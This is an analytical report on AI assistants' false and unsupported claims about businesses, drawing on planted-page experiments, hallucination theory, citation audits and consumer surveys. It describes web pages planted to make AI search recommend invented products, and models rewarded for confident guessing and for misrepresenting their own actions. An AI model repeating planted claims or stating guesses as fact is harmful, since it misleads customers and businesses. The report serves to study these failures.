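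The marketer Deana Burke had less success with an invented deodorant, Morrowen. *Into ChatGPT's Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work* reports that ChatGPT with web search put Morrowen first in all four answers to narrow questions about skin irritation. It did not name the brand in answers to 13 broader questions, and Claude and Gemini never named it. According to Dataiads, which sells software for online shops, the four answers came from only two questions. Native, an established brand, was still the most frequent first choice for the broader questions.

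Invented people did worse than invented products in another test. Kalicube's *Authoritas asked 9 AI models who to trust* reports that the search software firm Authoritas tested nine models on fake experts with planted quotes in the tabloid press. None of the models recommended them when asked for the leading experts on a subject.

Planted text therefore seems to work best when few other pages answer the question. Apollo-9 is a partial exception because the models recommended it when asked about wearable devices in general, but there were more than a dozen articles about it.

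Some cases arise outside experiments. When a reporter at the news organization ProPublica searched for an energy industry award, Google's AI Overview named Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals as a notable recipient. The company is legally registered, but everything on its website, including its claim to the award, appears to be fictional.

### What this means for real businesses

A company with many independent sources is probably better protected than Xarumei was, because a false page about it has to compete with accurate ones, and the models' training data may already cover the company. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these experiments planted a false claim about a well-documented real company, which would raise ethical problems.

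Agreement among several pages also offers little protection if the pages copy one another. Seer Interactive's *GEO Experiment* describes how several sites copied one negative 2018 review of the agency, and assistants then repeated its complaint about high staff turnover as if several sources had confirmed it.

Even a well-known firm may have only one source for a particular fact. The Leeds plumber might have 200 reviews that mention prompt service but only one page that gives the year the firm was founded. If that page is wrong, the reviews won't help an assistant notice the mistake, so the plumber is not much better protected against a false founding date than an invented company is.

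The experiments can't show how often errors occur in ordinary use, because the researchers made sure that false text existed and usually asked questions that would lead to it. The share of claims that are wrong because of false pages depends on how often such text reaches the model and how often the model repeats it. For example, if false text reached the model for one claim in 100 and the model repeated it half the time, 0.5 percent of all claims would be wrong for this reason. A model could therefore recommend an invented company in nearly every run of Fractl's test and still have an error rate in ordinary use as low as the 1.9 percent that PPC Land reported from Empirank's audit.

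## Why models state unsupported facts, and whether citations help

An assistant can give a founding year for the Leeds plumber even if no web page has ever mentioned one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such inventions to how developers train and test language models. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. They asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

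### Facts without a pattern

Developers first train a model to imitate a very large body of text. The model can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns. But names don't predict facts such as a person's birthday or the year a plumbing firm opened. If the text gives that year only once or not at all, the model may assign equal probability to 1998 and 2003.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, writing true statements and sorting statements into true and false. For the sorting task, they mix true statements with an equal number of random but plausible falsehoods. They count the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement more than a set probability. A model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

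error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of true statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. The first stage of training tends to make δ small. Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3 percent. If a model misclassifies 10 percent of birthday statements and δ is close to zero, at least 19.7 percent of the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

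For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The rule builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many facts appear only once, many others probably never appear, and the model has to guess those. The model may still get some facts right that appear only once.

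The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text includes outdated directories, so the true error rate could be higher. But the result covers only the first stage of training, and it doesn't make invention inevitable, because a program can look up answers in a fixed database and otherwise respond "I don't know".

### When a guess pays

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance more often, but most tests discourage this. They typically give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and one gave partial credit.

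They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t.

Suppose the Leeds plumber belongs to a trade association and only one page, the association's member list, mentions it. The model has not retained that page, but many similar firms are members, so it has a 60 percent chance of being right if it says the plumber is a member. If it had retained the page, that chance might be 95 percent.

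| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual scoring) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

*Expected scores for stating the membership, calculated from the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. "I don't know" scores zero in every row.*

Under the usual scoring, the model should always claim the membership. With a threshold of 0.75, it should do so only if it remembers the page. (The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2 points, but its formula gives 3.)

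Accreditations are less arbitrary than birthdays, so a guess about them is more likely to be right. British law requires gas engineers to register, so "on the gas register" is a good guess for any firm that installs gas boilers, but "member since 2011" is a much worse one. This may partly explain why Empirank could confirm so few accreditation claims without finding that many were false. A model that guesses from what is typical of the trade will often be right about a firm's credentials, even if no accessible page records them.

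OpenAI's results suggest that a model may rarely decline to answer. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that one version of GPT-5 correctly answered 46 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and incorrectly answered 49 percent. It apparently declined to answer only about 5 percent. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have scored −3 points per 100 questions, and with a threshold of 0.75, −101. A model that always answered "I don't know" would have scored zero with either threshold.

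Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing is weaker than their mathematical argument about the first stage. They show that guessing raises test scores, but they do not report an experiment in which a model trained under their scoring rule guesses less. Their explanation is plausible because developers compete on these tests, but other parts of training could also encourage confident answers.

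### What web search changes

If a search finds the association's member list, the model can copy the plumber's entry instead of having to remember it. When the search finds the right page, a fact that appears only there is as easy to state correctly as one that appears on a thousand pages. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations.

But search doesn't change the reward for guessing. If the member list doesn't appear in the results, the model is back at 60 percent confidence, and the usual scoring still favors an answer. This is a particular risk for local businesses because trade bodies' member lists can be hard to search.

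The theory also doesn't cover a model that faithfully repeats a false page. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up paper, points out that an earlier version of the theory counts any statement the source documents can contain as a fact. By that definition, a model that copies a directory's wrong opening hours has not hallucinated, but one that correctly guesses an unpublished founding year has. The 2025 paper instead defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. An auditor who reports a "hallucination rate" therefore needs to explain which definition the rate uses.

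### Empirank's results by citation and source

A citation ought to help customers tell which statements are guesses. Empirank compared recommendations with and without citations, and PPC Land reports that the evidence confirmed 59.9 percent of the 1,199 claims in cited recommendations and 53.4 percent of the 58 claims in uncited ones.

The difference is 6.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 13 points:

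1.96 × √(0.599 × 0.401/1,199 + 0.534 × 0.466/58) ≈ 0.13

The true difference could therefore range from about 7 points in favor of uncited recommendations to 20 points in favor of cited ones. This range is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the 58 claims as independent, but they describe only 12 businesses. To reduce the margin of error to 6.5 points, Empirank would have needed about 280 uncited claims, from nearly 60 businesses.

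The uncited descriptions were also shorter, with 4.8 testable claims per business compared with 7.1 in the cited ones. The model may have found little about those 12 firms, and if so, the auditor would have had trouble finding evidence too. Cited recommendations could then have more confirmed claims even if citing a page didn't improve accuracy.

The results differ more clearly by type of source. The evidence confirmed 75.2 percent of the 105 claims whose only sources were first-party, meaning pages run by the business itself, and 57.5 percent of the 1,064 whose sources were all third-party. The gap is nearly 18 points, with a margin of error of about 9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

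But the two groups may contain different kinds of claims. A plumber's website usually lists the address and services, which are easy to check. A directory may add a rating or the number of years in business. The comparison may also be partly circular, since the auditor may have checked some claims against the same website that the assistant copied.

Empirank did not conclude that first-party sources produce more accurate answers. PPC Land says that conclusion would have suited companies that sell AEO services.

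### One link for several claims

Empirank recorded citations for whole recommendations, so they are a weak guide to whether individual claims are supported. Suppose an assistant writes that a Leeds plumber has an office on Kirkstall Road, works nights and belongs to a trade association, then links to a directory that gives only the address. The cited page supports one of the three claims, but a customer who opens the link and finds the correct address may assume that the rest is right too.

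Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, developed a way to check sentence by sentence whether sources support an AI product's answers. The Salesforce-led study covered nine AI search and research products in August 2025. Each product was asked 303 questions, 168 about debated issues and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. Software split the answers into statements, downloaded the listed sources, and filled in two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The first grid recorded which sources each statement cited, and the second recorded which sources supported it, according to an AI judge.

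In the plumber example, suppose the assistant attaches the directory link to all three statements and lists the plumber's website without citing it. The website mentions night work but not the address. DeepTRACE would then give these scores:

- One statement in three, the membership, has no support in any listed source.
- One citation in three is accurate, because the directory supports only the address.
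- The answer cites one of the two sources that it could have cited correctly, since it omits the website for the night work.

DeepTRACE also calls statements without a supporting source "unsupported", but unlike Empirank, it looks only at the sources listed with the answer.

| Product | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
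| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5, web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat, deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

*Six of the nine products, from Venkit and colleagues. Deep research modes search in many steps and write long reports.*

You.com and Perplexity did better in ordinary search mode, where between 23 and 47 percent of relevant statements lacked support. The products differed so much that an average such as "a third of statements" would be misleading. GPT-5's web search is the closest to what Empirank tested, and fewer than a third of its citations supported the statement they were attached to. In deep research mode, nearly four out of five of OpenAI's citations did, so poor citations are avoidable in these systems.

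The highest failure rates are hard to reconcile with the other results. Perplexity's deep research answers averaged about seven relevant statements and six citations, and 58 percent of the citations were accurate. That much support seems inconsistent with a 97.5 percent failure rate, unless most of the accurate citations belonged to statements the software had judged irrelevant.

The AI judge is another weakness, because its verdicts on 100 test items had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels. About 15 percent of the source pages would not open, and the researchers left them out, so some statements may have had support on a page that nobody checked. Questions about computational hydrology are also harder to answer from a single page than questions about a plumber's opening hours.

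### Right answers that the sources do not support

The New York Times asked the AI company Oumi to analyze Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Oumi published its analysis in April 2026. It put SimpleQA questions to Google, saved each overview and extracted the passages it cited (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). Oumi used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether each overview answered the question correctly, then used its own model to check every claim against the cited passages.

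The main results cover 1,609 overviews written by Google's Gemini 3 model. About 91 percent gave the correct answer, but only 39 percent were both correct and fully supported by their sources. Another 52 percent were correct but included at least one claim that the cited passages did not support. The cited passages supported 67 percent of all 4,876 claims.

Webb calls the other third of the claims hallucinated, which goes too far if the word implies that they are false. Oumi had the correct answer to each question but no answer key for the additional claims. For example, an overview might correctly name a building's architect and add a completion date that the cited passage omits. The date could be right, and it could appear elsewhere on the same page, because Oumi checked only the passage that Google highlighted.

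The figures suggest that a lack of source support has some value as a warning sign that an overview is incorrect. The passages supported about 68 percent of the claims in correct overviews, compared with about half in incorrect ones. But a reader who checks one claim in an incorrect overview will still often find that the source supports it.

Oumi also compared 158 questions that Google had answered with both Gemini 2 and Gemini 3.

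| Result | Gemini 2, late 2025 | Gemini 3, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

*Shares of all 158 questions, from Webb.*

The technology news site The Decoder reported the 37 and 56 percent as shares of correct answers, but those shares would be about 42 and 60 percent. The fall in full support, from 52 to 38 percent, is probably too large to be chance. The gain in accuracy, about eight questions, is less certain.

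Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder. It objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3 points of each other on SimpleQA and on a corrected version that Google prefers. This reply answers the complaint about errors but not the one about realistic questions. Oumi checked its support model by hand on only 25 accurate overviews, and it sells tools for building such models.

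Still, the test gives some idea of how much search helps. GPT-5 answered fewer than half of the SimpleQA questions correctly in OpenAI's test, probably from memory. Google's overviews answered about nine in ten correctly on the part of SimpleQA that Oumi could analyze. The models and question sets differ, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. For a simple fact about a plumber, finding a page that states it probably matters more than any improvement in the model's memory.

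### When the search finds the wrong page

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 questions each about same-day BBC stories over two weeks in February. The best chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6 percent correctly. Across all six, 1,497 of the 12,600 answers (about 12 percent) were wrong.

The researchers used three AI models to sort the wrong answers by cause. In 38.8 percent of them, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material. In another 32.7 percent, it had answered from a related source with different facts. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always gave the right answer.

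One question that produced the second kind of error asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7 percent, but one chatbot answered 10 percent after finding an English industry website that gave 10 to 12 percent. Similarly, an assistant that cannot find the Leeds plumber's price list may quote the average call-out fee from a national guide. The citation would be real and the page would support the figure, but it would be a national average rather than the plumber's own price.

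The sources the chatbots cited also depended on which websites they could use. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers and GPT-5 cited it in 0.2 percent, probably because the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its pages and some companies comply. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the research paper behind the audit, notes that users cannot see these differences in which sources are available to each chatbot. Likewise, if a plumber's website blocks an AI company's crawler, the assistant may have only directories to cite.

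Questions containing a small error caused much larger problems. The researchers changed one detail in some of the American and Canadian questions, such as who had made a statement. The accuracy of the four leading models fell from 88 to 96 percent to between 19 percent for GPT-5 and 70 percent for Grok 4. Gemini 3 Pro detected 80 percent of the false details but still answered only 55 percent of the questions correctly. A customer could run into the same problem by asking when the plumber's Bradford branch opens if the only branch is in Leeds.

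The high scores on the ordinary questions probably overstate how well chatbots would do on local businesses, because BBC stories are much easier to find than most plumbers' websites. Each question also offered five possible answers, so a chatbot that found nothing could still guess right one time in five. When the researchers asked for free responses instead, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points.

Fortune (2025) reported on an older test in which Columbia University's Tow Center found that eight AI search tools were wrong more than 60 percent of the time when citing news articles and rarely admitted uncertainty. That error rate is far higher than the one in Stanford's test, but the two cannot be compared directly because the Tow Center measured whether the tools could identify and cite an article.

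### OpenAI's own error figures

OpenAI publishes factual-error results in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card from August 6, compares the new ChatGPT models with GPT-5.5 Instant, which they replaced. An AI grader with web access measured the share of false claims and the share of answers with at least one. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60 percent fewer factual errors on each of three sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations where users had reported an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60 percent fewer errors on the third set and about 30 percent fewer on the other two.

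OpenAI chose these prompts because models often get them wrong, and it warns that the results do not show how common errors are in ordinary use. ChatGPT changed models in the same month that Empirank collected answers for its audit. If Empirank tested the older model, and if the 60 percent reduction also applied to local businesses, the claim-level error rate would fall from 1.9 to about 0.8 percent with the newer model. At seven claims per business, about 5 percent of businesses would have at least one error.

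OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) reports that, on conversations users had flagged for errors, Astra made "substantially fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. This test, too, used unusually difficult cases.

The most relevant figures for ordinary use come from late 2025, when OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Aigazine reports that 0.8 percent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong and that 5.8 percent of its answers contained at least one major error. These rates are somewhat lower than Empirank's 1.9 and 11.0 percent, and in both tests the error rate is much higher for whole answers than for individual claims. But OpenAI's second figure counts only major errors, and most ChatGPT conversations are not about local firms.

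Figures from different cards do not reliably show a trend. In its original tests of GPT-5 with web browsing, OpenAI found that 4.5 percent of the thinking model's claims were wrong and 4.8 percent of its answers had a major error. In the GPT-5.2 comparison, according to Aigazine, GPT-5 Thinking scored 1.1 and 7.3 percent on these measures. The rate of wrong claims fell by three quarters while the rate of answers with a major error rose by half, which suggests that the test changed at least as much as the model did.

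OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's most widely quoted figure, a rate of 4.2 percent on an internal hallucination test, compared with 12.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It lists the test under alignment, and the accompanying text describes Astra as three times less likely to misrepresent its own capabilities. The figure therefore probably covers false claims such as saying it had opened a file, rather than false claims about companies.

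Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI changed the announcement after publishing it. The published rates fell from 4.2 to 2 percent for Astra and from 12.2 to 9.4 percent for Sol, then returned to their original values. OpenAI attributed the revisions to normal variation between test runs and to corrections. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card gives hardly any details of the test and omits even the number of items.

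## What customers do with AI recommendations

A false claim in an AI answer does harm only if someone reads it, believes it and acts on it. Most of the evidence on these steps comes from surveys by companies that sell marketing services or compete with AI search.

### How many people ask AI about local businesses

The most quoted figure comes from BrightLocal, which makes local marketing tools. Its *Local Consumer Review Survey 2026* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the share of Americans using ChatGPT and similar tools for local recommendations rose from 6 percent in 2025 to 45 percent in 2026. The 2026 survey covered 1,002 adults. BrightLocal's *Nearly Half of Consumers are Asking AI for Business Recommendations* defines the 455 AI users among them as people who had used an AI tool for local recommendations in the last 12 months, so a single use was enough to count.

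The survey question may have changed between the two years. The AI figure belongs to a list of review sites, and SearchLab (2025) described the previous year's list as the places people go to read reviews. Someone who had asked ChatGPT for a plumber might not have said they read reviews there. But wording is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because SOCi found a similar one. The *2026 Local Discovery Index* (2026), SOCi's third annual consumer study, found that 52 percent of the more than 1,000 Americans surveyed had used AI to research a local business in the last 30 days, up from 9 percent a year earlier.

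Three other surveys asked similar questions. PPC Land (2026) reports on one that Yelp commissioned from the polling firm Morning Consult. Yext, a company that manages business listings, reports another in its *Consumer Search Behaviors Report* (2026). EMARKETER's *Google holds local search dominance as consumers compare sources before buying* summarizes a third, which BrightLocal ran in July.

| Survey | What people said they did | Share |
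|---|---|---|
| Yelp, February 2026 | Use AI to find local businesses at least monthly | 57% |
| BrightLocal, published February 2026 | Used AI for local recommendations in the last 12 months | 45% |
| Yext, March 2026 | Used AI for local search in the past month | 47% |
| SOCi, published September 2026 | Used AI to research a local business in the last 30 days | 52% |
| BrightLocal, July 2026 | Use AI monthly for local recommendations | 31% |
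| BrightLocal, July 2026 | Used AI during a local search | 23% |

*Survey figures for American consumers.*

These figures don't fit together well, because Yelp's monthly share is higher than BrightLocal's yearly share from about the same time, yet anyone who uses AI every month has also used it in the past year. Some respondents may have counted reading the AI summaries at the top of Google's results as AI use. Pew Research Center, which has nothing to sell, found in *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) that 60 percent of adults ever read them.

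The last row is the most useful for judging how many customers could see a false claim, because it concerns a single search. According to EMARKETER's *Consumers are starting local searches on Google, then scattering*, the July sample was 1,227 people who had looked for a local business online in the previous three months. Of 100 such people, 23 would use AI. If each of them read one answer recommending three firms, and Empirank's 11 percent applied to each firm, about seven would read at least one false claim.

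### Trust and checking

In the Yelp survey, 65 percent of 2,202 American adults had used AI search in the past six months, but only 15 percent trusted it "a lot". Sixty-three percent double-check its answers against sources such as news websites and review platforms. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points. Yelp benefits if people believe AI answers need checking on a review site, although it also licenses its reviews to OpenAI.

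"A lot" is a high bar, and other questions about trust get more favorable answers. BrightLocal found that 63 percent of AI users trust AI recommendations and 10 percent distrust them. In Yext's *2026 Consumer Search Behaviors Report* (2026), which covers several countries, 75 percent of AI users rated their trust at 4 or 5 out of 5, and 59 percent said it had grown over the past year. SOCi put that share at 27 percent. Localogy's *Local Business Discovery Is Changing in the AI Era* (2026) concludes from SOCi's results that consumers largely don't trust AI, but the other 73 percent include people whose trust stayed the same, perhaps at a high level.

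The surveys agree more closely on behavior than on trust, and all three found that few people act directly on an AI recommendation. Only 19 percent of SOCi's respondents would contact or visit a recommended business directly, and 18 percent of AI users in BrightLocal's July survey felt ready to contact one without checking. Yext found that 5 percent go straight from the AI answer to a purchase. This finding is more credible because it comes from companies that disagree about trust.

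However, customers who "check" a recommendation seldom test what the assistant wrote. In SOCi's survey, the most common next step was to read reviews (33 percent), followed by looking at the firm's social media (20 percent), searching for its name (16 percent) and consulting several sources (12 percent). BrightLocal's figure of 88 percent refers to people who check the reviews an AI tool cites, with 51 percent looking at whether the review is legitimate and 37 percent at where it came from. Yext (2026) counts any step that "confirms or extends the AI's answer" as verification, so a customer who opens the plumber's website only to book a visit would count as having verified the recommendation.

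People may also misjudge their own habits. Near Media's *The Verification Loop* (2026), a summary of a conversation about SOCi's study, notes that only 18 percent of respondents said pictures matter when they choose healthcare, while research on actual behavior shows patients scrolling at length for photos of doctors. Checking facts sounds responsible, so respondents probably overstate how often they do it. Comparing sources also takes time, and someone with a burst pipe has less of it than someone planning a new bathroom.

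SOCi also asked AI users about errors. 67 percent said they had received wrong information about a local business at least once, and 30 percent said it had caused a real problem. The first figure covers everything a person remembers reading, so it can be much higher than Empirank's rate per business. If 11 percent of recommended businesses have a false claim, someone who reads about nine of them has a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one false claim. If people notice only half of these errors, they would have to read about roughly 20 businesses to have a similar chance of noticing one. The survey is therefore compatible with Empirank's rate but can't confirm it.

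### Website visits after a recommendation

Similarweb, which sells web traffic data, tracked the desktop browsing of consenting Americans from July to December 2025, so its study doesn't rely on people's memory of what they did. PPC Land reports that the study, published in June 2026, covered three pairs of competing brands in finance, travel and beauty. Similarweb selected people who had asked ChatGPT a relevant question without naming the brand, got a recommendation for it, and had not visited its website in the previous four weeks. It then counted their visits to the site over the next seven days.

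| Brand that ChatGPT recommended | Visited that brand | Visited its competitor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Express | 7.2% | 3.1% (Capital One) | 2.3 |
| Capital One | 14.2% | 3.8% (American Express) | 3.7 |
| Skyscanner | 9.5% | 7.6% (Kayak) | 1.3 |
| Kayak | 12.0% | 3.4% (Skyscanner) | 3.5 |
| Sephora | 7.9% | 3.3% (Ulta) | 2.4 |
| Ulta | 7.6% | 4.6% (Sephora) | 1.7 |

*Visits within seven days, from Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT recommendations drive more brand website visits*; ratios calculated from its figures.*

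Similarweb's *Being Recommended in AI Makes Users 2.5x More Likely to Visit* attributes the increase in visits to the recommendation. Its 2.5 figure matches the average of the six ratios, each of which compares two different brands. A fairer test compares visits to the same brand after ChatGPT recommended it and after ChatGPT recommended a competitor. For example, 7.2 percent visited American Express after ChatGPT recommended it, compared with 3.8 percent after ChatGPT recommended Capital One. The same-brand ratios also average about 2.5, so differences in the brands' popularity don't explain the result.

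Earlier interest in a brand might explain some of the visits that follow a recommendation. Someone who wants a credit card with airport lounge access may already be thinking of American Express, and their question about lounges may also lead ChatGPT to recommend it. Their interest would then have caused both the recommendation and the visit. Similarweb excluded people who named the brand or had visited recently, but not people who had seen its advertisements or had it in mind. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, researchers would have to randomize which brand the assistant recommends.

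Similarweb also found that 55.9 percent of visits after a recommendation came through search, compared with 40.4 percent of other visits. It describes these as branded searches, in which people type the company's name, but the published breakdown has only one category for search, so some visitors may have typed a general phrase like "cheap flights" instead. Part of the difference would probably exist without AI, because people who haven't visited a site recently are less likely to have bookmarked it.

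The effect on a local plumber could be quite different. All six brands are large national or international companies. The panel also covered only desktop computers, while BrightLocal found that 73 percent of local searches begin on a mobile phone. A plumber's customers may also call without visiting a website. Still, at least 85 percent of the people in each of Similarweb's groups did not visit the recommended brand's site that week. If local customers behave similarly, many people who read a false claim about a firm will never contact it.

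### A wrong phone number

An assistant might recommend the Leeds plumber but get one digit of the phone number wrong. This kind of error is probably common, since Insites found that ChatGPT gave a mismatched number for 30 percent of the businesses it recognized.

If SOCi's percentages apply, 19 of 100 customers would call or visit right away. Those who called would usually reach a dead line or a stranger and realize the number was wrong. Another 49 would read reviews or search for the firm's name, and would probably see its number on Google or a review site. Near Media's *Start with Google, Alexa+ Local, SEO v. AEO, Local AI Varies* notes that AI users typically go to Google for reviews, directions or contact details. Many of the 49 would call the right number without noticing that the assistant had given a different one. The remaining 32 would look at social media or several sources, which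 often list a phone number too.

A plumber can lose work even when every customer notices the error. A customer with water coming through the ceiling may call the next firm in the answer, and the plumber will never know about the lost customer.

A wrong phone number is harder to notice if it belongs to a similar business. If the assistant gives the number of Smith Plumbing in Bradford instead of Smith Plumbing in Leeds, whoever answers will give the name the caller expects. A scammer posing as the firm would be even harder to detect.

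### A false accreditation

Suppose an assistant recommends a plumber and gives the right phone number, but wrongly states that the plumber is on the official gas register. The customer reads reviews that praise the plumber's punctuality. The firm's social media page shows tidy bathrooms, and its Google listing confirms the address and hours. None of this shows whether the plumber is registered, but it may make the customer more confident in the whole description.

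To catch the error, the customer would have to look up the plumber in the register or ask for proof of registration. Few customers would do this, and even Empirank's audit left most accreditation claims unconfirmed. The customer may not discover the error even after the job, since a badly fitted boiler can run for some time before anything goes wrong.

PPC Land argues that because so many people double-check AI answers, a wrong claim gets checked, and the check either confirms the brand or contradicts it. This is reasonable for a phone number, but the usual check neither confirms nor contradicts a claim about an accreditation, because the customer looks at pages that don't mention it.

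SOCi's survey gives a rough idea of how many people such a claim could influence. Brand and credentials were among the most important factors for 34 percent of people choosing financial services and 32 percent choosing healthcare. This category combines brand names with staff credentials and certifications, and SOCi did not ask about trades such as plumbing. If a third of 100 customers cared about gas registration and one in ten of those looked it up, about 30 would rely on the false claim. The wrong phone number would directly affect at most 19 of the 100, and most of them would discover the problem within a minute.

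The plumber loses calls because of the wrong number, but the false accreditation may bring the plumber extra work while harming customers and properly registered competitors. If the assistant instead writes that a registered plumber is unregistered, the firm could lose work without anyone checking the claim. In the surveys, people report what they do after a recommendation, so the results include little about customers who read something false and never considered the firm.

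### Whether anyone has measured lost sales

No published study appears to have measured the sales a business lost because of a false AI claim. SOCi warns that brands with inconsistent information lose customers without knowing it, but its survey contains no sales data. The survey found that 63 percent of consumers had walked away when a business couldn't answer a question they needed answered, but this concerns missing information rather than AI errors. Similarweb counted website visits but did not check whether ChatGPT described the brands accurately. Some companies have alleged losses in court, but individual cases can't show how common such losses are.

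Owners are not well placed to estimate the losses themselves. In a BrightLocal survey discussed in Near Media's *Small Businesses Think Google Doesn't Matter. Their Customers Disagree* (2026), 23 percent of owners named AI tools among their top two sources of new customers, and 22 percent named Google. But 61 percent of consumers start a local search on Google or Google Maps, and 8 percent start with an AI tool. If owners misjudge where their customers come from, they will have even more trouble counting the potential customers they lost.

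A study like Similarweb's could better measure how accuracy affects visits by grading each recommendation for accuracy and comparing later visits. If 10 percent of people visited after an accurate description and 8 percent after an inaccurate one, researchers would need about 3,200 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Little-known firms may have both more errors in their descriptions and fewer visitors, so researchers should preferably follow the same firms before and after an assistant's description of them changes. For plumbers, they would also have to count phone calls and completed jobs, because a website visit may not lead to a sale.

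## Correcting false claims and suing over them

An owner who finds a false claim in an AI answer can try to get it corrected or sue over it. Correction is much cheaper, but there is little evidence about how well it works.

### Empirank's advice

Empirank advises companies to start with basic facts, such as their name, address, phone number, opening hours, service area and branches. It then recommends making sure that their services, credentials and awards match on their own website and on authoritative outside profiles. It also advises them to escalate the most serious errors and to retest the assistant with the same prompts after correcting the sources.

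The audit did not test any of this, and PPC Land points out that the retest is only a proposal. The order is sensible for a firm that customers can't reach. But the evidence confirmed nearly all of Empirank's identity claims and only a fifth of its accreditation claims. A plumber whose address and phone number are already right could therefore reasonably start with credentials.

An assistant's answers vary, so the retest also needs more than one answer per prompt. If the assistant gives the wrong hours in one answer in ten, an owner would need to collect 29 answers before the chance of all of them being correct fell below 5 percent.

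Even then, the answers may have changed because OpenAI updated the model or the search found different pages. To test whether its corrections caused the change, an agency could list 40 errors about its clients, correct 20 chosen at random, and wait a few weeks before correcting the rest. If both groups improved equally in the meantime, the corrections probably made no difference.

### Seer Interactive's study of its own brand

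The marketing agency Seer Interactive checked what six AI products said about it between May 1 and June 9, 2026. It listed 87 facts and descriptions of itself, including its founding year, offices, executives and services. It then collected 28,123 answers to 1,562 prompts, about three per prompt from each product.

| Product | Accurate | Inaccurate | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Mode | 74.2% | 1.7% | 24.1% |
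| ChatGPT | 71.6% | 1.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini | 67.5% | 4.3% | 28.2% |
| Perplexity | 67.5% | 3.3% | 29.2% |
| Google AI Overviews | 66.3% | 5.7% | 28.0% |
| Claude | 52.6% | 1.1% | 46.3% |
| Average | 66.0% | 2.8% | 31.2% |

*Share of answers about Seer Interactive, as the agency graded them.*

Seer describes the 31 percent as cases in which the products declined to answer, but in many of them the products probably answered and left Seer out. When Seer asked for digital marketing agencies based in Philadelphia, for example, it got a long list of other firms. Comparative prompts like this one had a "no answer" rate of 80.3 percent, while direct questions about Seer got an accurate answer 90.4 percent of the time. These rates imply that comparative prompts accounted for about a third of all answers and more than four fifths of those counted as "no answer". The products therefore rarely refused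 to answer a direct factual question about the agency.

Three kinds of error accounted for roughly half of the inaccurate answers. The products listed Seer's closed San Diego office 223 times, credited Seer with services it doesn't offer, such as reputation management, 109 times, and gave the wrong headcount 85 times. A business owner who finds a similar pattern could remove many errors by correcting a few facts.

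It is less clear whether the answers would change as a result. Seer reports that it had already changed the assistants' story about its high staff turnover, which came from one 2018 review. But the study does not include a retest of the San Diego office or the other errors it found. Seer, which sells this kind of correction work, estimates that answers take days to weeks to change after a company corrects an outdated directory or clarifies its own website, and months or more if the model learned the error in training.

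Seer's website was the agency's most cited source, with 35 percent of 219,349 citations. The rest came from more than 9,000 other sites, and the agency could edit or influence only about a dozen of them.

### Different remedies for incorrect and unsupported claims

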